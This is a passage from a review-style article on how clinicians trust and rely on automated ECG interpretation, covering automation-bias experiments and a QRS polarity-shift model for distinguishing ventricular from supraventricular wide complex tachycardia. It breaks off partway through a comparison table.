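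Older EU law offers the woman little more. Elul and colleagues read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to human intervention and to a meaningful explanation of algorithmic decisions about them, but the article only covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a doctor looks at the program's answer, checks lead V6 and then chooses a treatment, the doctor has made the decision, and Article 22 would normally not apply.

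## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The FDA expects doctors in a hurry to rely too much on software, and Article 13 of the AI Act is meant to help them use the software's output appropriately. Trust is a doctor's attitude to a program, trustworthiness is the program's quality, and reliance is the doctor's actual use of its answers. Any of the three can be high while the others are low, but discussions of this problem often use the word "trust" for all of them.

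### How the three come apart

Trust is an attitude, a clinician's willingness to depend on a system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which deserves trust if it is reliable for the task and its makers are open about its limits. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the clinician accepts the system's answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting the answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

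In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) favour a definition of appropriate reliance that requires a person to be able to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. A doctor who accepts every answer from a program that is right 95% of the time will usually be right, but is not relying on it appropriately by this definition, because they accept the wrong answers too.

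If the program that gave the woman a 90% probability of VT does badly on recordings from this hospital's machines, a junior doctor who has seen it get three cases right in a row may still trust it. A senior colleague may distrust an excellent program because they have learned from years of bad printouts to ignore whatever the machine prints. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports that UK clinicians recalled being told in training to ignore the printouts. A doctor alone at night, with no cardiologist to ring, may follow a program they have little confidence in because they have nothing better.

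Clinicians can also say they trust a tool and then ignore its advice. Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) came close to showing this in *Tell Me or Show Me?*, a study of 23 physicians at a German university hospital. Each physician read nine ECGs, three of them with a written diagnosis that supposedly came from a very good but imperfect algorithm but was in fact always correct. The physicians scored 56% on the plain ECGs and 80% on those with the diagnosis, so they still lost a fifth of the marks with the right answer in front of them. Yet 14 of the 23 preferred this version to the others. Preferring a tool is not quite the same as trusting it, but a survey of preferences would not have revealed that physicians were rejecting correct advice. The researchers suggest that some physicians didn't believe the diagnosis because they couldn't find the relevant signs in the trace.

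### How researchers measure them

Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) asked 44 ECG readers in Siena to rate their trust in AI for reading ECGs before and after they worked through 20 cases with a simulated AI. The 25 residents and 19 specialists started with similar ratings. The residents' trust rose clearly afterwards, while any change among the specialists was small enough to be due to chance.

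It is hard to say which group was right. The simulated AI diagnosed 70% of cases correctly, well above the readers' own average, so the residents had some reason to trust it more. But the researchers had also made its first five answers correct to avoid putting the readers off. A rating at the end can't show whether a resident believed the AI when it was right or when it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to trust ratings in general, since people can rate a system highly merely because it tends to agree with them.

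To judge whether a program is trustworthy, the program itself has to be tested on new patients, using measures such as sensitivity, specificity and calibration. The result applies only to the task and the kind of patient tested. *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, an interview study from 2026, argues that overall accuracy is not enough and that programs should also be tested in conditions such as emergency settings, rare conditions, different ECG machines, poor signals, misplaced electrodes and the effects of drugs. A program that detects the woman's rhythm could do well on clean recordings from a heart clinic and badly on a trace that a nurse recorded in a hurry from a frightened patient. No score measures openness about a program's limits, so someone has to check whether the documentation discloses the known failures.

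Researchers measure reliance by observing what people do. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the usual measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right, so a person who consistently follows bad advice would score highly on both.

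Other measures separate right advice from wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Two further ratios look only at cases where the first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is correct:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right.
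- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong.

A person who relied on the AI perfectly would score 100% on both measures, while someone who always followed it would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

### An invented example with 100 ECGs

In a made-up example, an AI answers "VT" or "not VT" on 100 ECGs and gets 90 right. A clinician reads the ECGs once with the AI's answers alone and once with the same answers plus explanations. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one always leaves the clinician with the right one.

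| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 90 (80%) | 85 of 90 (94%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 40 points | 14 points |
| Clinician's correct final answers | 78 | 87 |
| AI's correct answers | 90 | 90 |

With explanations, the clinician's accuracy rises from 78% to 87%, but the clinician becomes worse at telling right advice from wrong. They were twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one without explanations, and now they accept most answers of either kind. Their accuracy improves because they accept more advice and most of it is right. A study that measured only accuracy would count the explanations as a success.

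The clinician does worse than the AI alone, with or without explanations. Their score is the AI's 90 correct answers, minus the right answers they reject, plus the wrong answers they reject. That is 90 − 18 + 6 = 78 without explanations and 90 − 5 + 2 = 87 with them. To beat the AI, the clinician has to reject more wrong answers than right ones, which is difficult when there are nine times as many right ones. Accepting every answer would score 90, but the clinician would no longer be checking the AI.

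The gain also depends on the AI staying accurate. If the AI were right on only 70 of the 100 ECGs, perhaps because the hospital had bought new machines, and the clinician kept the same habits, the clinician would get 74 right without explanations and 72 with them. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 73%. The harm from each kind of error matters too. In the original example, the explanations lead the clinician to keep 13 more right answers and accept 4 more wrong ones. If those 4 were VTs that the AI had called "not VT", and the patients received verapamil, the harm might outweigh the benefit of nine extra correct readings.

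The acceptance rates also don't show what the clinician would have answered alone. Suppose that before seeing any advice, the clinician agreed with the AI on 66 of its 90 right answers and 3 of its 10 wrong ones. That leaves 24 cases where the AI could correct the clinician and 7 where it could mislead them. Without explanations, the clinician switches to the AI's answer in 6 of the 24, a relative AI reliance of 25%, and keeps their own answer in 6 of the 7, a relative self-reliance of 86%. With explanations, the clinician switches in 19 of the 24 (79%) and keeps their own answer in only 2 of the 7 (29%). The 3 wrong answers that the clinician already shared with the AI count as accepted in both versions, although the advice didn't change the clinician's mind.

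With only ten wrong answers, a change from 4 to 8 could easily be due to chance. A real study of this size could measure the gain in accuracy far better than the loss of judgement. This is one reason experimenters often plant errors in the advice.

### Experiments with wrong ECG readings

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The computer interpretations on ECG printouts are useful for studying it because doctors have had them for decades and many are wrong.

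*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) reports an early trial in which 30 internal medicine residents read 23 ECGs with and without the computer's reading. Correct readings raised the share of findings that residents identified correctly from 53.1% to 68.1%. Incorrect readings lowered it from 56.7% to 48.3%, though this drop could be due to chance. The effect on agreement was clearer, as residents made the same mistake as the computer 34.6% of the time without seeing its reading and 67.7% of the time after seeing it. So about half of the apparent acceptance of wrong advice was not automation bias, because the residents would have made those mistakes anyway.

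*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) measured treatment decisions as well as diagnoses. After reading a short case description, 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine interpreted one ECG and chose what to do. Some copies carried a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, and the others had no computer reading. The false reading made no significant difference to how the residents interpreted the ECG. But 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who did not. Among residents who had themselves diagnosed ischaemia, the figures were 54% and 25%, perhaps because the false reading made them surer of their diagnosis. A single ECG is limited evidence, but the result suggests that experiments which record only the diagnosis can miss part of the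 harm from false readings.

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) is the largest of these experiments on planted errors. Fifteen cardiology fellows and fifteen fellows from other branches of internal medicine, all at one Czech hospital, each read the same 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals, for a total of 9,000 readings. In one round they had no computer diagnosis. In another they saw a single proposed diagnosis, which the researchers had made wrong on half of the ECGs. In the final round they chose from four proposals, one of which was always correct.

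The cardiology fellows accepted 89.6% of the correct single proposals and 30.7% of the wrong ones. The other fellows accepted 87.5% and 42.3%. The gap between these rates, the measure used in the invented example, was about 59 points for the cardiology fellows and 45 for the others. Both groups could tell good advice from bad fairly well but still accepted roughly a third of the planted errors. The conditions were artificial. The fellows had no patient history to contradict the computer, which probably made errors harder to spot. But advice that is wrong half the time should make readers suspicious, and they might accept more errors from a program that rarely fails.

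The round with four proposals gave the second-best results, behind the ECGs with a single correct proposal. Novotny and colleagues think that several options stop readers from fixing on one answer, and recommend that machines print more than one. This resembles Miller's idea of software that lists the possibilities without giving a verdict. The evidence for printing several options is weaker than it appears, because the correct answer was always on the list, which no real program can guarantee. All the fellows also did this round last, after reading each ECG twice.

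Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018) appear to analyse the same 9,000 readings in *Automation bias in medicine*, so their paper is not independent confirmation. They report that when the proposed diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell by 43.20% among the cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the others. A wrong proposal also lowered the fellows' confidence in their readings, which suggests that they sometimes sensed a problem, but it weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. Confidence would therefore be a less reliable guide to when to overrule the machine in the cases where doctors need it most. The team also tried to predict which readings were correct from the reader's confidence, age, experience and specialty, and did only 6.56% better than a simple guess.

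Other experiments show the benefit of computer readings but don't show separately how people perform when those readings are wrong. In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023) had 892 people, from nurses to cardiology fellows, read 30 ECGs without the computer's report and then the same 30 with it. Accuracy improved by 15.1%, and participants took 52 seconds less per ECG. Some of the gain may come from seeing the ECGs a second time. The published averages also combine correct and incorrect reports, and as the invented example shows, an average can rise while readers become worse at catching the computer's errors.

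Doctors also miss software errors in ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019) covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECG software had diagnosed one of these two rhythms. The diagnosis was false for 89 patients, and doctors failed to correct it for 36 of them, or about 40%. Twelve patients then received anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding, without a good reason. The share of errors missed is close to that for the non-cardiology fellows in the Czech experiment, though this may be a coincidence. The study can't show whether the software misled the doctors or they made the same mistake independently. Still, they were treating real patients and could look up the history.

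### Which readers were most swayed

Less specialised readers seem to be the most easily swayed, but the ECG evidence is not strong. In the Czech experiment, fellows from outside cardiology accepted 42.3% of the wrong proposals, against 30.7% for cardiology fellows, but with fifteen people in each group the difference could be chance (p = 0.13). Seeing proposals also changed the non-cardiology fellows' performance more. The two groups were equally accurate when the proposals were correct, but wrong proposals probably widened the gap in accuracy between them. The cardiology fellows were more confident than the others even when their readings were dangerously wrong.

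Kashou and colleagues found that less experienced readers also benefit more from the computer's report, which improved medical students' interpretations by 19.9% and cardiology fellows' by 10.9%. Knowing less gives people more to gain from good advice, but it also makes them less able to recognise bad advice.

In routine work at the Los Angeles hospital studied by Chiu and colleagues, physicians with under 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of the printed reports, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years and 28.4% for those with more than 36 years. The data don't include a verified diagnosis for each ECG, so a low rate of changes could mean that physicians trusted the printout too much, or that their ECGs were easy and the printout was right.

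The clearest comparison by experience comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers rated 79.7%, 81.3% and 82.3% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly. Experience helped with the wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced readers lost almost half of their accuracy.

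Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians offered ChatGPT answers containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered answers without them. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

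## QRS polarity shift, a rule-like feature in full

To reject a program's wrong answer, a doctor needs something to check it against. For the woman with the wide complex tachycardia, that could be the reversed QRS complex in lead V6. A cardiologist can judge by eye whether a complex points mainly up or mainly down, but a computer needs an exact definition. May and colleagues published one in December 2024, along with models that use it to separate VT from SWCT.

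### From areas to polarity

In a QRS complex, an upward wave is an R wave, a downward wave before it is a Q wave, and a downward wave after it is an S wave. The hospital's ECG software works out one typical QRS complex for each lead and measures the area between each wave and the zero line, in microvolt-milliseconds (µV·ms). May and colleagues add these areas, counting those above the line as positive and those below it as negative. They call the lead positive if the sum is above +250 µV·ms, negative if it is below −250 µV·ms, and equiphasic if it is in between.

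The table applies this to two of the woman's leads, using invented areas in µV·ms:

| Lead and recording | Area above the line | Area below the line | Sum | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V6, old ECG | 28,000 | 4,500 | +23,500 | Positive |
| V6, tachycardia | 4,000 | 46,000 | −42,000 | Negative |
| V3, old ECG | 15,100 | 14,950 | +150 | Equiphasic |
| V3, tachycardia | 9,000 | 38,000 | −29,000 | Negative |

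The cut-off of 250 µV·ms is a sixteenth of the area of one small square on standard ECG paper (40 ms × 100 µV = 4,000 µV·ms). May and colleagues don't explain in the main text why they chose this value. Because the middle band is so narrow, most complexes that look balanced to a cardiologist will still be classed as positive or negative. If the upward area in V3 on the old ECG had been 15,250 µV·ms instead of 15,100, a difference too small to see on paper, the sum would have been +300 and the lead would have been positive.

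Area and height can also give different polarities. Suppose a lead has an R wave 1,000 µV tall and 40 ms wide, followed by an S wave only 500 µV deep but 120 ms wide. If both waves are triangles, their areas are 20,000 and 30,000 µV·ms, so the net area is −10,000 µV·ms and the polarity is negative. A doctor who compares heights will call the complex mainly positive. Slow, shallow waves are common in wide complexes, which are the ones the doctor needs to judge.

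### Comparing the two recordings

A lead can be positive, negative or equiphasic on each of the two recordings, which gives nine possible combinations. May and colleagues group these into three categories. A polarity shift is a change from positive to negative or the reverse, as in the woman's V6. A partial polarity shift is a change into or out of equiphasic, as in her V3. If the polarity is the same on both recordings, there is no shift.

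Their models receive only the category for each lead, not the direction or size of a reversal. A sum that grows from +5,000 to +60,000 µV·ms counts as no shift despite the large change in the complex, while one that moves from +300 to −300 µV·ms counts as a full shift even though the two complexes would look almost the same. This makes the feature easy to describe but discards information that a careful reader would use.

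### The WCT Polarity Code

The comparison requires an old ECG, which many patients don't have. For them, May and colleagues defined a companion feature, the WCT Polarity Code, which records whether each of the twelve leads is positive, negative or equiphasic during the tachycardia. Certain combinations are well-known signs of VT. For example, if lead aVR is positive and V6 is negative, the wave is travelling in a direction that isn't expected from a conduction fault in one of the normal branches.

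Single entries in the code are not very informative. A positive aVR and a negative lead I modestly favoured VT at both hospitals in the study. Some associations appeared at only one hospital, such as the slight association between a positive V1 and VT in the testing group. A polarity shift, by contrast, strongly favoured VT in all twelve leads at both hospitals, and the absence of a shift strongly favoured SWCT.

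However, the twelve leads are not independent evidence. The six limb leads come from only three electrodes, so the sums in two of them determine the sums in the other four, apart from small measurement errors. If lead I has a sum of +10,000 µV·ms and lead II has −4,000, lead III must have −14,000, aVL +12,000, aVF −9,000 and aVR −3,000. A doctor who sees reversals in four limb leads may therefore be seeing a single change in the direction of the wave.

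### Why the direction changes

The feature works because SWCT, unlike most VT, usually takes the same route as the patient's ordinary beats. If one branch of the His-Purkinje fibres was already blocked before the attack, the QRS complex usually keeps almost exactly the same shape. If the branch fails only at the fast rate, the shape changes, but the fibres allow only four common patterns: left-branch block, right-branch block, or right-branch block combined with a block in either of the two main divisions of the left branch.

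VT can start almost anywhere in either ventricle, which May and colleagues call its "electrical freedom". In an ordinary beat, the wave through the thick left ventricle travels roughly towards V6, on the left side of the chest, and produces an upward QRS there. A VT that starts near the left side of the heart sends the wave away from V6 and produces a downward QRS. A VT that starts elsewhere may leave the QRS upward in V6 but reverse it in other leads, so the comparison covers all twelve.

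The same physiology supports a second feature in the models, the percentage of monophasic time-voltage area, which is the share of total QRS area in leads where the complex has a single wave. Kashou, LoCoco and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Computerized electrocardiogram data transformation enables effective algorithmic differentiation of wide QRS complex*. In most SWCTs the electrical signal spreads quickly through the working fibres and then slowly through muscle, often in opposite directions, so a lead tends to record several waves. VT tends to spread more evenly from its starting point and produce a single wave. The typical value was 55.6% in VT and 11.7% in SWCT.

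### VT without a shift

Some VTs use the normal fibres, so they can look like the patient's ordinary beats. Mazur, Kusniec and Strasberg (2005), in *Bundle Branch Reentrant Ventricular Tachycardia*, describe a rhythm in which the wave circles down one branch of the fibres and up the other. Its QRS complex has an ordinary bundle branch block pattern and may be identical to the patient's complex in normal rhythm. In that case, a program that compares polarity would find no shift in any lead.

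This rhythm is uncommon but dangerous. In studies where doctors deliberately triggered tachycardias, it accounted for up to 6% of sustained VTs with a uniform QRS, but the share reached 40% among patients whose weakened hearts were not due to coronary disease. The rate often exceeds 200 beats a minute, and patients typically faint, nearly faint or die suddenly. The missing polarity shift would falsely reassure clinicians about patients at risk of sudden death.

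Fascicular VT causes a subtler problem. It starts in the divisions of the left bundle branch and, according to *Fascicular Ventricular Tachycardia*, makes up about 15% of VTs in people with structurally normal hearts. *Idiopathic Ventricular Tachycardia* describes its usual appearance as a fairly narrow QRS that looks like right bundle branch block plus a block in one left division. QRS polarity may reverse in several leads, but it would reverse in the same way in an SWCT with that combination of blocks, so the shift can't settle the diagnosis.

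Ordinary hospital records contain similar cases. In *The Wide Complex Tachycardia Formula*, May, DeSimone and colleagues (2019) listed the errors their earlier model made on Mayo Clinic ECGs. In one patient with VT, the QRS axis was −59° at baseline and −61° during the tachycardia, so the QRS is unlikely to have reversed in the limb leads, and V1 pointed down on both ECGs. The model gave this patient a 3.1% probability of VT. In another patient with VT, the axis moved by 3°, V6 stayed mainly positive and the QRS was 16 ms narrower than at baseline. The model gave a probability of 6.3%. Both the treating physicians and the ECG laboratory had diagnosed VT.

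### A shift without VT

Conversely, a supraventricular rhythm can reverse QRS polarity when it takes a new route through the ventricles. The QRS complex in lead V1 normally points down, and a new right bundle branch block usually turns it up, because the right ventricle now activates last and its wave travels towards V1. A reversal in V1 alone is therefore weak evidence of VT. In one of the Mayo Clinic errors, a patient's V1 went from mainly down to entirely up, although the treating physicians and the ECG laboratory both diagnosed SWCT. An abnormal extra pathway between atria and ventricles can cause reversals in other leads too. May and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how well their models work for such subtypes.

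Electrode mistakes can create a false reversal. *An Endless Riddle of Wide Complex Tachycardia* (Prasitlumkum, Kittiwongsopon and Rattanawong, 2026) describes an 81-year-old man with an old heart attack and a tachycardia of 150 beats a minute. His QRS axis was −62° on the baseline ECG and 122° during the tachycardia. This change reverses five of the six limb leads and leaves the sixth, aVR, nearly balanced. His doctors suspected VT, but an electrophysiology study showed a supraventricular rhythm with a right-branch block, and treating the tissue responsible stopped the episodes.

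Prasitlumkum and colleagues suspect that someone swapped the left-arm and left-leg electrodes for one of the recordings. The arithmetic fits, because such a swap turns an axis of *a* degrees into 60 − *a*, and 60 − (−62) is exactly 122. Some doubt remains, because they also describe the tachycardia in the electrophysiology study as identical to the first one, and the electrodes were presumably placed correctly in that study. The chest leads matched across the recordings while the limb leads disagreed, which was a useful warning sign. An automated comparison that reported five reversed leads without mentioning this pattern would make the evidence for VT look stronger than it was.

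A third source of false shifts is the choice of baseline. A pacemaker can start each beat from a wire in the ventricle, so a paced ECG doesn't show the patient's own conduction. Kaiwan and colleagues recognised their patient's SWCT by comparing it with recordings in which his device was not pacing. A program that used the latest ECG as its baseline could have chosen a paced one and found reversals unrelated to VT.

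Pacing may also have made the feature look better than it is. In the first of two groups in the 2019 Mayo Clinic data, 44% of VT patients had a paced baseline, compared with 6% of SWCT patients. If a paced baseline tends to produce reversals, pacing could account for some of the link between reversal and VT. Baseline bundle branch block was more common in the SWCT patients (64%, compared with 17% of VT patients), and a patient whose QRS is already wide for this reason will usually show no shift when a supraventricular rhythm speeds up. The woman's ordinary QRS lasts only 100 ms, which puts her in a group that is harder to classify. If she has SWCT, a bundle branch has probably just failed, and her V1 might reverse for that reason. The reversal in V6 is harder to explain this way.

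### How May and colleagues tested the feature

May and colleagues trained the models on ECGs from 421 Mayo Clinic patients seen between 2011 and 2016, then tested them on ECGs from 235 patients seen at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis between 2012 and 2014. Each patient contributed one tachycardia ECG and one baseline ECG. The test set included 103 patients with confirmed diagnoses. The other 132 test patients and 229 of the training patients had only a physician's diagnosis.

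The exclusions make the task somewhat easier than emergency work. May and colleagues left out grossly irregular rhythms, such as atrial fibrillation, as well as short runs of tachycardia and patients without a baseline ECG or a definite diagnosis. In the training group, the baseline was the first ECG recorded after the tachycardia had ended, typically 5.6 hours later. In the test group, it was the ECG nearest in time to the tachycardia, typically 16.2 hours away. But a doctor who has to choose a drug during the attack can use only an earlier ECG, which may be years old and predate a heart attack or a change of medication.

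They fitted five types of model to each of three sets of inputs. The models were logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest, a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups) and an ensemble that combines models. The first set of inputs contained the QRS duration, the monophasic percentage and the twelve polarity codes, all from the tachycardia ECG alone. The second replaced the codes with the twelve polarity shifts, and the third contained all twenty-six features.

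### What the old ECG added

Among the 103 patients with confirmed diagnoses, the AUC was 0.86 to 0.88 with the tachycardia ECG alone and 0.90 to 0.93 with the polarity shifts. Combining all features did not improve the AUC, which ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. Kashou and colleagues had already tested two logistic regression models on the same 103 patients, so the results can be compared directly. The table uses a 50% cut-off throughout, and its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

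| Model | Inputs | AUC | VTs found, of 48 | SWCTs recognised, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Kashou and colleagues | QRS duration and monophasic percentage | 0.87 | 38 | 46 |
| Random forest | The same two, plus polarity codes | 0.856 | 34 | 46 |
| Logistic regression | The same two, plus polarity shifts | 0.900 | 34 | 49 |
| Random forest | The same two, plus polarity shifts | 0.927 | 37 | 51 |
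| Logistic regression | All 26 features | 0.724 | 32 | 43 |
| Random forest | All 26 features | 0.921 | 40 | 49 |
| Logistic regression, Kashou and colleagues | Seven features, five of them changes from baseline | 0.95 | 40 | 51 |

The polarity codes seem to have added almost nothing. A formula with two inputs reached an AUC of 0.87, and none of the five model types did clearly better when also given twelve polarity codes. The polarity shifts did help. The improvement appeared in every model type and among patients without a confirmed diagnosis, so it is unlikely to be a result of using one particular fitting method.

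But the older seven-feature formula has the best result in the table. Five of its inputs measure how much the T-wave axis and the heights and areas of the QRS waves changed from baseline, not just whether the polarity flipped. Its lead of three VTs among 48 could be due to chance, so the table doesn't prove that this formula is better. It does suggest that sorting large and small changes into three categories worsens results.

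Logistic regression did worst when it had the most information, with its AUC falling from 0.900 to 0.724. May and colleagues attribute this to overlap among the features. The variance inflation factor, which measures how much such overlap adds to the uncertainty of a weight, exceeded 5 for every feature. Some overlap is unavoidable because of the geometry of the limb leads and because the codes and the shifts both depend on the polarity during the tachycardia. A feature with three categories usually needs two weights, so the formula would need about 50 weights, estimated from 421 patients. Weights estimated under these conditions can fit the Minnesota patients but predict poorly for patients in St. Louis.

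### The eleven missed VTs

The random forest with polarity shifts missed 11 of the 48 VTs. It classified 62 patients as having SWCT, including these 11. If a doctor had given verapamil to everyone in that group, 18% of the patients who received it would have had VT.

May and colleagues don't describe the eleven patients, so it's unclear whether the feature would have helped doctors catch the model's mistakes. If the ECGs showed no polarity shifts, perhaps because the VT used the normal fibres, a doctor checking the leads by eye would have made the same mistake as the model. If some showed clear shifts that the rest of the forest's calculation outweighed, a doctor could have noticed them and questioned the model's answer.

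The published results cover only a 50% cut-off, so they don't show how many of the eleven missed VTs a lower cut-off would have caught. The forest with all 26 features gives some idea of the trade-off between missed VTs and false alarms. It found three more VTs and mislabelled two more SWCTs, while its AUC hardly changed.

The forest with polarity shifts had a higher sensitivity, 84.6%, among patients without a confirmed diagnosis. May and colleagues interpret the similar performance in the two groups as a sign that their models work regardless of how the diagnosis was made. But a physician without an electrophysiology study has to rely partly on the ECG, and may have compared it with the baseline as the program does. The feature and the reference diagnosis would then be based on some of the same evidence, and would agree with each other more often than either would agree with the truth.

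### Which part of this is an explanation

The polarity shift is easy to read. If a program prints "V6 was positive at baseline and is negative now", the doctor can confirm it on the two traces. Of the other inputs, the doctor can read the QRS duration off the printout, but nobody at a bedside could add up the areas in twelve leads to check the monophasic percentage.

Each tree in the random forest is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether V6 shows a full shift and, if so, whether the QRS lasts more than 150 ms. A forest typically contains hundreds of trees, each built from a different random sample of the training patients, and the share of trees that end in "VT" is the model's probability of VT. Twelve leads with three categories each allow 531,441 combinations in principle, not counting the other two features, although the links between leads rule out many of them. No one can tell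 from looking at the woman's V6 how many trees would have reached a different result if it had stayed positive.

The sentence about V6 could therefore be true of her heart without being the reason for the model's answer. May and colleagues report importance scores showing that polarity shifts influenced the forest more than polarity codes did, but those scores describe the model as a whole and don't explain the result for one patient.

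A real rule would be something like "diagnose VT if any lead shows a full polarity shift". May and colleagues give likelihood ratios for each lead, but no sensitivity or specificity for a rule of this kind, so their study doesn't show how well a doctor would do with one. Multiplying the twelve ratios together would not be a safe substitute, because it would count the same change in direction several times. The closest thing to a readable rule in the study is a logistic regression on the polarity shifts, which found 34 of the 48 VTs, but doctors would still need a computer to apply its weights.

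The seven-feature formula is a weighted sum that is easy to follow, but most of its inputs are percentage changes in area or height that no one can see on the trace. The random forest uses inputs a doctor can see, but its calculation is hidden.

May and colleagues measured how often the models agreed with the reference diagnosis. No clinicians used the models in the study, so it provides no data on how quickly doctors decided, whether they relied on the answers or how much they trusted them. May and colleagues mention that their group has separately shown physicians a VT probability from an earlier model. They did not compare the new models with checklists such as the Brugada algorithm, and *Direct Comparison of Methods to Differentiate Wide Complex Tachycardias* covers only the team's earlier formulas.

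In a companion post, *Automated Differentiation of Wide QRS Complex Tachycardia*, the team says that automated answers would allow rapid decisions in urgent settings. They list comparison with manual methods and integration into emergency work as future tasks. They make no claim about trust in either the paper or the post.

Kashou and colleagues disclosed that four of them, including May, could benefit financially from intellectual property related to their models. Washington University in St. Louis' undated licensing page, *New Process for Diagnosing Abnormal Heart Rhythms Automatically*, offers an automated method from the team and lists a randomised trial of its effectiveness as still to come.

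## The argument that simple features make a model trustworthy

May and colleagues make no claim about trust, but their work invites one. A doctor can see that a QRS complex has changed direction, so a program built on such changes seems to deserve more confidence than a neural network that takes in raw voltages. Someone who holds this view could set out the case as follows:

1. A clinician can check the feature on the trace, and can do so quickly.
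2. There is a medical reason for the feature to track the disease.
3. The model decides by the feature in the way a clinician would.
4. The model loses little accuracy by using such features.
5. The clinician will therefore catch the model's errors and trust it to the right degree.

The last statement is the conclusion, and it depends on the other four. Wide complex tachycardia is a good test case for those four, because doctors have tried for decades to tell VT from SWCT by visible signs on the ECG, and researchers have measured how often they succeed.

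### Rules that doctors apply by hand

The best-known rule is the Brugada algorithm, from *A new approach to the differential diagnosis of a regular tachycardia* (1991). A doctor first looks in the six chest leads for an RS complex, an upward wave followed by a downward one. If no chest lead has one, the diagnosis is VT. Otherwise the doctor measures the longest interval from the start of an R wave to the lowest point of the S wave, and anything over 100 ms means VT. The doctor then checks whether the P waves run independently of the QRS complexes, and finally whether the shapes in V1, V2 and V6 fit patterns typical of VT. If none of the four steps indicates VT, the diagnosis is SWCT. In the original test on 554 tachycardias, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 98.7% and a specificity of 96.5%.

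The Vereckei rule, from *New algorithm using only lead aVR for differential diagnosis of wide QRS* (2008), needs only lead aVR, which views the heart from the right shoulder. Ordinary beats travel away from the right shoulder, so their QRS complexes usually point down in this lead. A doctor diagnoses VT if the complex opens with an R wave, if it opens with a small wave that lasts more than 40 ms, or if the first downstroke of a mainly negative complex has a notch. If all three signs are absent, the doctor still diagnoses VT unless the trace moves further vertically in the first 40 ms of the complex than in the last 40 ms, because VT usually starts slowly, in muscle away from the fast fibres.

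The VT score combines seven signs, several of which also appear in the other two rules. *Dataset and analysis of automated and manual methods to differentiate wide QRS* (LoCoco, Kashou and colleagues, 2024) describes six of the signs as worth one point each and independent P waves as worth two. One point is enough for a diagnosis of VT.

*Wide Complex Tachycardia Differentiation* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2020) reviews several stepwise rules, including the limb lead algorithm, which is the closest to the polarity features. Under this algorithm, the diagnosis is VT if aVR shows a single upward wave, or if the waves in leads I, II and III all point mainly down. It is also VT if the three leads that view the heart from below (II, III and aVF) show single waves in one direction while at least two of the other three limb leads show single waves in the opposite direction. The doctor can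 apply the algorithm without measuring anything or having an old ECG.

These signs differ greatly in how quickly a doctor can check them. Standard ECG paper moves at 25 mm a second, so 40 ms is one millimetre of paper and 100 ms is two and a half. A doctor who applies the Vereckei rule to the woman's trace has to judge whether a small wave is wider than a millimetre, while it is easy to see that her V6 points down. Kashou and colleagues estimate that the most trusted sign, independent P waves, can be recognised in roughly a fifth of VTs on a 12-lead ECG. Larger waves often cover the P waves, and in up to about half of VTs the signal travels back up to the atria, so the P waves are not independent.

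### Two electrophysiologists and 213 ECGs

LoCoco and colleagues asked two electrophysiologists to apply the Brugada, Vereckei and VT score rules to 213 tachycardia ECGs from 104 patients in St. Louis. They worked separately, without knowing the diagnoses, which an electrophysiology study or an implanted device had confirmed. A computer ran five formulas on the same tachycardias. *Direct Comparison of Methods to Differentiate Wide Complex Tachycardias* gives the results for 212 of the ECGs, 111 of which were VT. The table leaves out two of the formulas.

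| Method | Who applied it | ECGs used | Correct diagnoses | SWCTs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vereckei rule | Electrophysiologists | Tachycardia only | 65.3% | 36.4% |
| Brugada algorithm | Electrophysiologists | Tachycardia only | 75.2% | 57.4% |
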